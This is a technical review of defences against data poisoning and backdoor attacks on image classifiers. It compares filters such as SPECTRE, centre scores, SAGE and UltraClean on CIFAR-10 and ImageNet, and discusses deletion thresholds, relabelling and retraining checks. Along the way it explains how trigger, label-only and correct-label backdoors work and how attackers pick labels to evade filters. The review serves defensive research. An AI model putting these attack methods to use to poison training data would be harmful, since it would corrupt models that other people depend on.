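If adding an eleventh training image with a red square raises the average confidence score from 2.0 to 2.5, the strength of the square at k = 10 is 0.5. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because adding enough poisoned examples takes the trigger from having no effect to controlling the model's prediction. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as the trigger instead.

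The researchers train many models on random halves of the data to find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like. They use the results to estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They then search for groups of examples that strongly support each other's labels, and delete the examples that appear in these groups most often.

The table shows the accuracy of retrained models on images with the trigger in four wrong-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Higher is better. Without any defence, accuracy on clean images was about 86%.

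| Poison in the data | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, test 1 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, test 2 | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 1.5%, test 3 | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 5%, test 4 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | not reported | 85.2% | 83.7% |

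The three feature-space filters mostly failed, including SPECTRE, which had removed the backdoor in its own paper's tests. Given these results, a defender probably should not rely on spectral and activation filters, although Abbasi and colleagues call them effective against many wrong-label and patch attacks. Incompatibility clustering did slightly better than the new method here, but the new method did better against some correct-label attacks.

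The new assumption can also fail. In test 2, even a random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Using the estimated strength to identify the poison gave an AUROC of only 0.609. When the researchers trained on random samples of 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. But they had diagnosed the problem by looking at images they knew were poisoned, which a defender could not do.

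The method also takes a huge amount of compute, since each experiment required training 100,000 models. Because it looks for a strong feature, whether or not that feature is malicious, it could flag useful clean examples in an unpoisoned dataset.

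## How much to delete, and how to judge the result

A suspicion score ranks the training examples, but the defender still has to decide how many to delete. The defender needs to remove enough poison to stop the backdoor from working while keeping the clean data that the model needs, and usually doesn't know how much poison there is, or whether there is any. The most direct way to judge a deletion is to retrain the model on the remaining data and see how it behaves.

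### Ways to set the cut

Dey and Islam use three deletion rules. A fixed threshold deletes every example that scores above a set value. A total budget deletes a set number of the highest-ranked examples across all classes. A per-class budget deletes the same share of every class, such as the top 20%.

A fixed threshold is easiest to justify when the score has a plain meaning. A neighbour score above 0.5 means that most of an image's neighbours have a different label. In the two main label-only attacks, each with 1,500 false labels, flagging images above 0.5 caught 91.3% of the false labels for truck-to-deer and 67.7% for dog-to-cat. The same threshold is useless for the centre score, which is a difference between two similarities and rarely exceeds 0.5. It flagged 61 images in the truck-to-deer attack and three in the dog-to-cat attack.

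Otsu's method picks the threshold that divides the scores into the two most distinct groups. A defender with a trusted set can instead choose a threshold that flags only a small share of the trusted images. The table shows how these rules performed with the neighbour score in the dog-to-cat attack.

| Threshold | Images flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 2,728 | 67.7% | 37% |
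| Otsu's method | 5,917 | 95.7% | 24% |
| 5% false alarms, using 1,000 trusted images | 3,739 | 81.9% | 33% |
| 2% false alarms, using 1,000 trusted images | 1,492 | 38.8% | 39% |

Otsu's method caught far more of the poison than the fixed threshold did, but it also flagged over twice as many images. Dey and Islam did not retrain a model without the images that Otsu's method flagged, so the effect of deleting them on the attack is unknown.

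*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for image-text pairs that also determines how much to delete. It ranks the pairs in several ways, using signs such as repeated phrases and captions that differ from those of similar images. It then searches for a cutoff that separates pairs that rank as suspicious in several rankings from the rest. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. After retraining, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups. The filter also deleted pairs from datasets that contained no poison.

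### Scores that are only comparable within a class

A single deletion budget for the whole dataset can fail badly if the scores have a different scale in each class. Suppose that clean birds score up to 10, clean cats score up to 4, and dogs mislabelled "cat" score 6. The dogs stand out among the images labelled "cat", but a filter that ranks all the images together will delete the birds that score above 6 before any of the dogs.

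SPECTRE has this problem because it measures each image against the spread of its own class. Dey and Islam first gave it a total budget of 2,728 deletions in the dog-to-cat attack. The class labelled "cat" contained 1,499 of the 1,500 false labels, but SPECTRE made 2,372 of its deletions in other classes and caught only 23.3% of the poison. If it had made all 2,728 deletions in the "cat" class, it would have caught 80.5%. Dey and Islam therefore gave SPECTRE a per-class budget in their main comparison.

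A per-class budget solves the scaling problem but wastes many deletions, because a defender who doesn't know the target class has to delete from every class, even if nearly all the poison is in one. On CIFAR-10, deleting 20% of each class removes 10,000 images. Identifying the target class first would avoid many of these deletions. Hayase and colleagues proposed a way to do so, but Dey and Islam's main comparison deletes from every class.

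The neighbour score is better suited to a total budget, because a score of 0.9 means that 90% of the neighbours have a different label, whatever the class. But similar classes, such as cats and dogs, will probably still produce more false alarms than others.

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean low precision

When poison is rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate flags mostly clean examples. Let p be the share of the data that is poisoned, r the filter's recall and f its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean examples it flags. Then

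precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 100 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 poisoned examples and 2,495 clean ones, so its precision is only 3.7%. If 10% of the data were poisoned, the same filter would have a precision of 68%. To reach 50% precision with 100 poisoned examples, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.19%.

Precision this low also occurs in experiments. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, each containing a faint pattern. The method caught 99.1% of the poisoned images with a precision of 2.2%. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 22,500 images, nearly half the dataset.

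Abbasi and colleagues suggest using label-error scores to choose examples for people to review. The table shows this applied to the 2,590 flagged examples, with error rates from Zeng and colleagues' annotators. Those annotators caught 89.2% of the poisoned examples that had both altered images and altered labels, but wrongly flagged 9.13% of clean images. Using these rates for flagged images assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's.

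| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| In the original data | 100 | 49,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | 2,495 |
| Deleted after review | 85 | 228 |
| Put back after review | 10 | 2,267 |
| Left in the final data | 15 | 49,672 |

The review saves 2,267 clean examples from deletion and raises precision to 27%, but it also triples the number of poisoned examples left in the data, from five to 15. At 30 seconds an example, the review would take about 22 hours. If clean data is plentiful, it may be safer to delete everything the filter flags and review only a sample to find out whether an attack took place.

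The assumption that the reviewer's errors are independent of the filter's is probably wrong. Clean images that a filter wrongly flags are likely to confuse people too, so the reviewer might delete more than 228 of them. The poisoned images that the filter catches may also be the more obvious ones, in which case the reviewer would put back fewer than ten.

### The price of catching 90% of the poison

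In October 2026, Dey and Islam compared filters by how many clean images each had to delete to catch at least 90% of the false labels. The centre score in the table is the trimmed version, computed on features from the frozen encoder DINOv2. The other four methods use the model trained on the poisoned labels.

| Method | Clean images deleted, truck-to-deer | Clean images deleted, dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|
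| Centre score | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
| Loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

In the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE caught 84.9% of the false labels and spectral signatures caught 76.4%, even after deleting half of every class.

The gap between the centre score and SPECTRE comes partly from the deletion rule, because much of SPECTRE's loss of clean images comes from having to delete from every class. When given the target class in the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the false labels and deleted only 1,739 clean images, which is roughly competitive with the centre score. The truck-to-deer comparison is also slightly unfair to SPECTRE, because its 20% cut caught about 96% of the poison and a smaller cut might have been enough.

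The table is a fair way to compare methods, but a defender could not choose these cuts in practice, because finding the exact cut that catches 90% of the poison requires a list of the false labels.

### What happened after retraining

Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier after deleting images in ways that a defender could. To choose how many images to delete using the centre score, they counted the images with a neighbour score above 0.5, which does not require knowing how many images are poisoned. Each result is an average of three training runs.

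| Attack and filter | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer, no filter | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck-to-deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck-to-deer, centre score | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog-to-cat, no filter | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog-to-cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog-to-cat, centre score | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Deleting training examples by centre score removed the truck-to-deer backdoor and brought accuracy most of the way back to the 92.6% reached by a model trained on clean labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, the retrained model still classified about a quarter of the dog images containing the trigger as cats. Ordinary confusion between dogs and cats accounts for only about six percentage points of this.

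The attack also still succeeded in two other tests, 24.6% of the time for car-to-truck and 24.4% for cat-to-dog. All three of these harder pairs include images that would get an ordinary neighbour score under the wrong label: the 265 cat-like dogs mentioned earlier, 82 cats and 72 cars. Truck-to-deer has no such images.

The count did not predict how much of the attack would survive, since the three results were almost identical. The evidence that a count of zero makes a backdoor removable is also weak. Of the 90 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 29 have a count of zero, but the researchers trained models for only one of those 29. Computing the count also requires clean labels, so a defender could not use it to check a suspect dataset.

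### When the better score gives the less safe model

A filter with a better detection score can leave more of the backdoor in place. Dey and Islam compared several methods on DINOv2 features in the dog-to-cat attack. Each method deleted 2,728 images, so the results differ only because they chose different images.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
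| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Centre score, untrimmed | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Centre score, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

Confident learning had a higher AUROC than either centre score, but the attack was more than twice as successful after deletion by confident learning as after deletion by either centre score. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, whereas deletion removes only the top, here about 5% of the data.

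A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and two filters each delete the 2,728 images they rank highest. The first filter ranks 2,000 clean images above all the poisoned ones and the remaining clean images below them. Its AUROC is 0.959, but it deletes only 728 poisoned images. The second ranks 1,350 poisoned images at the top and scatters the other 150 at random among the clean images. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.950, but it deletes more than 1,350 poisoned images.

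AUPRC also doesn't reliably predict how often the attack will succeed after retraining. In the truck-to-deer attack, confident learning and the neighbour score had similar AUPRCs, of 0.584 and 0.614. After retraining, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time with confident learning and 8.6% with the neighbour score.

Some of the smaller reversals may be chance. The trimmed centre score had a higher AUPRC than the untrimmed one but left attack success slightly higher. That difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the trimmed version's attack success across three training runs, which was 2.5 points. The 42-point gap between confident learning and the trimmed centre score is much too large to be chance.

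The ranking of the filters also changed when the attacker knew which filter the defender would use.

### Why deleting more can stop helping

When the attacker chose labels to evade the centre score, one filter caught 45.0% of the false labels and another caught 28.4%. Yet Dey and Islam measured similar attack success after retraining, 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs each. They call this saturation but do not identify its cause.

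One possible explanation is that both filters left too much poison behind, about 825 false labels in one case and 1,074 in the other. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found a similar plateau with ordinary triggered poison. They planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, deleted a chosen share of them and retrained the model. Retraining did not help when more than 100 poisoned images remained (less than 80% deleted), but deleting all of them removed the backdoor. If the same applies to label-only attacks, further deletion would start to help again once few false labels remained.

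Deletion also had little room to help in this test. The attacker had weakened the attack by using only labels that looked ordinary, so attack success would have been only four or five points higher without any deletion. The test is therefore weak evidence for a general limit on what deletion can do.

A defender who has found only some of the poison can try to edit the trained model instead of retraining it. Selective Synaptic Dampening finds the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it worked against the triggered attack with only 10% of the poison identified, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. It failed completely when the poison was swapped cat and dog labels with no trigger. The researchers suggest this is because a trigger depends on a few parameters, while confusion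 between two classes is spread over many.

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved this method. They varied how much of the poison the defender had found, from a single example to all of it. On average, their version removed 93.7% of the poison's effect and reduced clean accuracy by 1.4 points, while deletion and retraining removed 40.7% of the effect.

### Relabelling and down-weighting

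A defender can also correct a suspicious label instead of deleting the example. If an image of a truck with the trigger is labeled "bird", changing the label back to "truck" teaches the model that the trigger does not mean "bird". This can counteract poisoned images that the filter missed.

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*. They trained an encoder on the images without the labels and compared each image's label with those of its neighbours. They deleted images whose labels disagreed with their neighbours', and relabelled those whose neighbours agreed strongly enough on another class.

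| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Deletion only | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| Relabelling only | 94.1% | 79.8% |
| Deletion and relabelling | 92.4% | 4.2% |

The deletion step removed all but 32 of the poisoned images, yet the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Adding relabelling almost eliminated the attack. The filter also rejected 11% of the clean images, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

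Relabelling can introduce new mistakes, so the researchers warn against relabelling a fixed number of images. They set the confidence threshold from the images the filter accepted. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) instead gets new labels for the suspicious images from a model trained on the images that appear clean, then continues training that model on the complete set.

Relabelling should work differently against label-only poisoning. Changing a truck's label from "deer" back to "truck" restores the original example, but the image contains no trigger, so training on it cannot teach the model to ignore one. Any false labels that the filter missed could therefore still plant the backdoor. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, and suggest trying relabelling and down-weighting next.

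Down-weighting reduces a suspicious example's influence on training by multiplying its loss by a weight, as Meta-Sift does. A weight of 1 leaves the example's influence unchanged, and a weight of 0 is the same as deleting it. A negative weight makes the model unlearn the example, as in the last stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning.

A training example's weight can change during training, so the defender doesn't have to make a final decision about it at the start. *Setting the Trap* (2023) gives suspected poison lower weights when training language models. Clean examples begin with somewhat higher weights, so the model learns them faster. Their loss then falls, which raises their weights further.

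*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) combines skipping and unlearning. The method uses ten verified images per class to predict a label for each training image. It skips images whose given label differs from the prediction, and unlearns those whose features are far from those of the verified images. It kept attack success below 10% and accuracy above 90% in the paper's three main tests, while every other method compared failed in at least one.

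The label check fails if the model has already learned the backdoor, so the researchers added the feature check to catch such cases.

### BackdoorBench

Most of these results come from a few attacks, and a defence can look good because its developers chose attacks that suit it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, January 2024) is a much broader comparison, with 11,492 evaluations covering 12 attacks, 16 defences, four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. It includes no label-only attacks and predates many of the defences described here.

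The researchers found activation clustering and spectral signatures ineffective on all four datasets and advise against using them. After filtering with either method, attacks generally succeeded more often when there was more poison in the data, probably because more of it got past the filter.

Anti-Backdoor Learning's success against one correct-label attack on CIFAR-10 depended on the poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, all 500 images it isolated were poisoned, but at 5%, none were. Testing only at 10% would have suggested that the method worked perfectly.

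The benchmark also uses a combined score called the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If attack success or clean accuracy rises, its term counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The centre score in Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat test would get about 0.85, which sounds good even though a quarter of the attack survived, so it is better to report attack success and clean accuracy separately.

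A third measurement, robust accuracy, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A model could stop classifying triggered trucks as birds but start classifying them as ships, which would lower attack success without raising robust accuracy. Defences that reduced attack success usually restored the correct classifications on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but often did not on the two datasets with 100 or more classes.

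### Computing costs

Retraining takes most of the computing time. In Dey and Islam's tests, training the classifier took 3,372 seconds, while computing the centre scores from the encoder's features took less than a tenth of a second. Encoding the images, filtering them and then training once took 8% longer than training alone.

SPECTRE took 2.00 times as long as ordinary training, because the defender must train one model on the poisoned data before scoring and another afterwards. A defender who already has the first model would save part of that time. The method of Guo, Pintor and colleagues took about 1.15 times as long as ordinary training.

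Properly comparing three filters, with three training runs for each, would take nine runs, or more than eight hours at the speed Dey and Islam measured.

### Checking the retrained model

A defender can check a cut in this order:

1. Retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data, with the same settings as before. Repeat the run if possible, since results vary by chance.
2. Measure accuracy on clean test images, both overall and for each class. A large fall in one class may mean that the filter deleted too many of its images.
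3. Measure attack success on known test triggers. To do this, plant a backdoor in a separate copy of the data, apply the same filter, retrain, and add the trigger to test images from other classes. Compare the result with a model trained without the planted poison, because some images will get the target label through ordinary mistakes.

Clean accuracy cannot replace the third check, since it looked almost normal after the centre score's cut in the dog-to-cat attack.

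The third check measures how well the filter removes backdoors that the defender planted. It cannot show that the original data is safe, because a real defender does not know the attacker's trigger, and a model that responds to none of the test triggers can still respond to the real one. Testing several triggers and poisoning rates, as well as label-only attacks, makes the check more informative but does not remove this limitation.

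A user or tester may later discover an input that triggers the backdoor. The method in *Delta-Influence* can use that input to trace the poisoned training examples. It estimates how much each training example contributed to the wrong prediction, then repeats the estimate after changing the input's label and altering the image, for example by blurring it. Poisoned examples tend to lose much of their estimated influence, so the method flags examples whose influence drops sharply under most of the changes. Starting from one affected input, it reduced attack success below 5% in all six main tests, while the next-best methods did so in three.

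## Poisoned examples whose labels are correct

In correct-label poisoning, every picture labelled "bird" shows a bird, so checking the labels reveals little. Adding a trigger to these pictures is rarely enough, so attackers often also alter each one slightly to make the bird harder for a model to recognise but still obvious to a person.

### Why the model learns the trigger

When the model already gives an ordinary picture a "bird" probability of 0.98, training on that picture raises the "bird" score with a strength of only 0.02. If the alteration lowers that probability to 0.10, the strength is 0.90, or 45 times as large. The altered pictures share few easily learned features except the trigger, so the model lowers its loss on them by linking the trigger to "bird".

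Turner and colleagues made some images harder to recognise by blending them with images of another class, and others by making small pixel changes that misled a separate model. The pixel changes worked better. With 75 of these images, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was over 50% for half of the ten target classes. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change.

The researchers suggest that the blended images were too blurry to show clear features of any class, so the model could classify them by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the label. The pixel changes, in their view, added features of other classes, so the model had to learn a link strong enough to override them. A backdoor needs a strong link because the trigger must later override the features of, for example, a truck. Tests with random noise fit this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned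 images strengthened the attack, while adding a lot weakened it.

Turner and colleagues also recorded the loss on 300 poisoned images of cars during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout. The model had therefore learned to rely on the trigger and could not recognise the altered cars without it.

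*HalluProbe* (2026) describes correct-label backdoors as generally weaker than wrong-label ones, but this is less true of recent attacks. In October 2026, Han and colleagues tested four that succeeded 90% to 94% of the time with 500 poisoned images. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack needed only 20.

### What the earlier checks can still catch

When a poisoned image has a correct label, a person comparing the two can notice only the alteration to the image. The annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed more than 86% of such images. Correcting labels does not help either, because the labels are already right.

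The loss of a model trained on clean data is still somewhat useful for detecting these examples. Changes that mislead one network often mislead others, so an altered image of a bird may get a high loss from the defender's model too. In the 2018 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues accept that a filter might flag their images as outliers, but they expect the images to pass inspection because ordinary datasets contain many poor-quality pictures.

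They ran their own filter on a dataset with 300 of these images. One of the 300 was among the 20 images with the lowest label probabilities, and its label looked correct. A random choice of 20 would include at least one about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the filter works. They also looked at the 20 poisoned images the filter ranked most suspicious and found none clearly mislabelled.

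Other correct-label attacks may not raise the loss at all. The Narcissus attack uses a trigger that pushes images strongly towards the target class. Adding this trigger to an image labelled "bird" may increase a clean model's confidence in that correct label, in which case a loss filter would rank the image among the safest.

Neighbour and centre scores depend on whether the alteration moves an image in feature space. Changes designed for a different network may have little effect on a frozen encoder, which would then place the altered bird among other birds with the same label. Dey and Islam got their good results with such an encoder on unaltered images with false labels, so those results do not apply to this case.

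Abbasi and colleagues recommend examining a model's features or changing how it trains, instead of checking labels. Such methods have had mixed results. The table shows part of a comparison in *RPP* (2026) that includes two correct-label attacks. The SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

| Detector | SIG: poison caught | SIG: clean images flagged | Narcissus: poison caught | Narcissus: clean images flagged |
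|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 61.0% | 20.1% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 78.9% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 85.1% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| ASSET | 86.7% | 20.0% | 92.1% | 4.3% |

Activation clustering and Anti-Backdoor Learning flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones when tested against the Narcissus attack. ASSET did far better, but if 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, it would flag about 460 of the poisoned images and 2,130 clean ones.

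### Poison aimed at a single image

The Deep k-NN study by Peri and colleagues was an early sign that neighbours' labels can expose correctly labelled poison. In one test, their neighbour vote removed 799 of 800 poisoned images. They also tried a second attack, which surrounds a chosen image with five poisoned ones in feature space. Across 102 sets of five, the vote removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. The attacks failed every time in both tests.

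The filter that removes the images farthest from their class centre caught 509 of the 510 poisoned images, but it also removed 9.1% of the clean ones. It caught only about half of the poisoned images in the first test, so its success depends much more on the attack.

The researchers recommend setting k, the number of neighbours, to between one and two times the size of a class. With a much larger k, even a clean image's neighbours come mostly from other classes, so the vote starts to remove good data. The method also needs enough clean images in the class that surrounds the poison. It became less reliable when that class was less than about 70% of the size of the others, but copying its images solved the problem.

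These attacks have no trigger. To make a model classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog, the attacker alters pictures of frogs so that the network represents them much like that aeroplane, and leaves the label "frog" unchanged. The altered frogs lie among aeroplanes in feature space, so a defender can detect them by comparing their labels with their neighbours'.

A backdoor has to work on any image that contains the trigger, so the attacker has no single photograph to imitate. The poisoned bird images can stay among other bird images, and the vote will keep them whatever the value of k. Peri and colleagues say their method may work less well if the poisoned images do not lie among images of another class.

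### How SAGE uses verified poison

Most defences that need a trusted set use only clean examples. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, also uses a few examples that someone has confirmed to be poisoned. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 classes, so that images of the same class lie close together. Then freeze it.
2. Verify 22 images from the suspect dataset: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.
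3. Compare every other image with these 22 and compute a weighted vote.
4. Delete the images that score 0.5 or more.

The score of an image is

score = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here, gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sⱼ is the similarity between its features and those of the image being scored. τ controls how much more the most similar images count. If τ were 0, all 22 verified images would count equally and every image would score 2/22, or about 0.09.

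Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned images, 0.6 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.1 to the other 18 images. Its score is 0.93, so SAGE deletes it. An image with a similarity of 0.6 to the poisoned images and 0.8 to the clean images of its class would score 0.07. The paper gives τ as about 13.0 in one place and 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. With 3.5, the first image would score 0.44 and stay in the data.

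Unlike an ordinary classifier, SAGE does not fit any parameters to the 22 images, so it cannot memorise them. Training the encoder took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

### Results without a trigger

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven correct-label attacks. Three of these (feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching) use no trigger and target a single image. The first two place the poison near or around that image in feature space, while gradient matching chooses poison that changes the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants.

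The table shows average results over 20 trials on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. Each range covers three limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel.

| Attack | Poison found by Deep k-NN | Poison found by SAGE | Images deleted by SAGE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34–115 | 490–497 | 769–995 | 15–35% | 0% |
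| Bullseye polytope | 65–219 | 496–500 | 832–858 | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 19–56 | 480–496 | 827–897 | 75–100% | 0–5% |

In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, though single trials may have found fewer. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean, so it lost at most about 500 clean images, or 1% of the dataset.

Deep k-NN did much worse in these newer tests than in its original paper. One likely reason is that Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisoned images that had worked. Feature collision usually failed in the newer tests, so many of its poisoned images may never have moved close to the target image in feature space, and their neighbours may have had the same label as they did.

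The fall in attack success may not come entirely from the filters. In one gradient-matching test, Deep k-NN deleted only 205 images, 19 of them poisoned, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%. Deleting 0.4% of the data should not lower accuracy by five points. The researchers may have trained the defended models differently from the undefended one, which could itself have weakened the attack. A difference in training would not affect the counts of poisoned images found.

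On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found a smaller share of the poisoned images, 126 of 250. Attack success fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20).

### Results against backdoors

The other four attacks were backdoors, and each poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. One was Narcissus, and the other three, called Wicked Oddities, use older triggers but choose carefully which images to poison. Han and colleagues trained every model in these tests with the same settings, which makes the comparison more reliable. The table shows attack success after each defence.

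| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Wicked, patch trigger | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked, blended trigger | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked, wave trigger | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

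The three Wicked attacks succeeded least often against FLARE, which looks for unusual activity in all layers of the network. But FLARE deleted so much data that accuracy on clean images fell to between 46% and 55%, too low for the model to be useful. With SAGE, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%.

SAGE weakened all four backdoors but removed none of them. The paper calls it the only defence that suppresses the attacks without discarding too much data, but that claim is too strong. Against Narcissus, activation clustering reduced the attack's success rate to a third of what it was with SAGE, and lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points more. The blended-trigger attack still worked almost half the time after SAGE.

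The paper does not report how many images SAGE deleted in the backdoor tests, so the figure of 480 out of 500 applies only to attacks without a trigger. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points in the Narcissus test, which suggests that SAGE may have deleted more clean images there.

Activation clustering's success against Narcissus is also hard to reconcile with the comparison in *RPP*, where it caught only 9.3% of the poisoned examples. The two studies may have used different settings, and a defender should not rely on either result alone.

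### Where verified poison could come from

The researchers already knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to recognise two of them. Zeng and colleagues' results imply that an inspector would catch at most 14% of the altered images. At that rate, if 1% of the data were poisoned, the inspector would have to check about 1,430 images to catch two. This would take about 12 hours at 30 seconds an image.

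The inspector would also flag about 130 clean images, and would not know which two of the 132 flagged images were poisoned. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert who can tell poisoned images from clean ones. They did not test what happens if a poisoned image ends up among the verified clean ones.

The choice of clean images matters too. With two clean images from each class, SAGE needed two poisoned images to find most of the poison, and it wrongly deleted about 200 clean images. When the researchers picked the clean images at random, SAGE needed about five poisoned images and wrongly deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean ones, probably because the random picks included few or no images from some classes.

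An attack that has already succeeded is a more realistic source of verified poison. *Poison Forensics* (2021) traces such an attack back to the training examples that caused it. It groups examples by their effect on the model's parameters and repeatedly discards benign groups until only the poison remains. In tests on three wrong-label and three correct-label attacks, it reached over 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. A defender could verify a few of the examples it finds and use them with SAGE to search later batches of data, as long as the attacker keeps using similar poison.

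SAGE depends on that similarity even within one dataset. An attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this would make the attack somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues point out this weakness but leave testing it to later work.

### Removing the trigger to see what changes

Turner and colleagues found that the model misclassifies their altered images once the trigger is gone. A defender who does not know the trigger can still try to blur it away. Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, train a model on the suspect data and make two smoothed copies of each training image. One copy replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, and the other with an average of pixels from similar-looking areas. The score is the total change in the model's probabilities:

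score = Σₖ |pₖ − p′ₖ| + Σₖ |pₖ − p″ₖ|

Here, pₖ is the probability of class k for the original image, and p′ₖ and p″ₖ are the probabilities for the two copies. Suppose an image containing the trigger has probabilities of 0.98 for "bird", 0.01 for "truck" and 0.01 for "frog". If these change to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for both copies, the score is 2.72. If a clean image starts with the same probabilities and they change only to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for both copies, its score is 0.12. The method deletes a fixed share of the images, those with the highest scores, and retrains the model.

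The table shows results for three correct-label attacks when the defender did not know the target class. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters training images, without adding a visible trigger, so that the network represents them similarly to triggered images from another class.

| Attack and dataset | Images deleted | Poison found | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
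| Turner and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | none | – | 100.0% | 87.7% |
| | 10% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| | 20% | 94.7% | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| | 30% | 97.4% | 1.6% | 85.0% |
| SIG, traffic signs | none | – | 51.5% | 95.5% |
| | 10% | 9.5% | 40.1% | 96.5% |
| | 30% | 39.9% | 1.9% | 88.5% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | none | – | 48.0% | 50.3% |
| | 1% | 57.3% | 9.2% | 50.1% |
| | 4% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 50.1% |

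The first attack poisoned 2,000 images. Deleting 20% of the data left about 107 of them, and the attack still worked half the time. Deleting 30% left about 52, and the attack almost never worked.

That test was easier than it looks because it allowed pixel changes four times as large as the limit Turner and colleagues had set to keep the labels believable. Changes that large often made an image appear to belong to another class, so a person might have noticed them. At the original limit, with the target class known, the filter caught 75.6% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 25.5% of the time.

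The SIG result is weaker still. The filter caught 39.9% of the poison, while deleting 30% of the images at random would catch about 30%. About 89 of the 148 poisoned images stayed in the data, so it is not clear why the attack stopped working. The hidden-trigger result is the most impressive, because only 400 of more than a million images were poisoned. Zhao and Lao compared their filter with published results for spectral signatures on ten ImageNet classes. Spectral signatures had missed all the poison in eight of them, while the filter caught between 72% and 100%.

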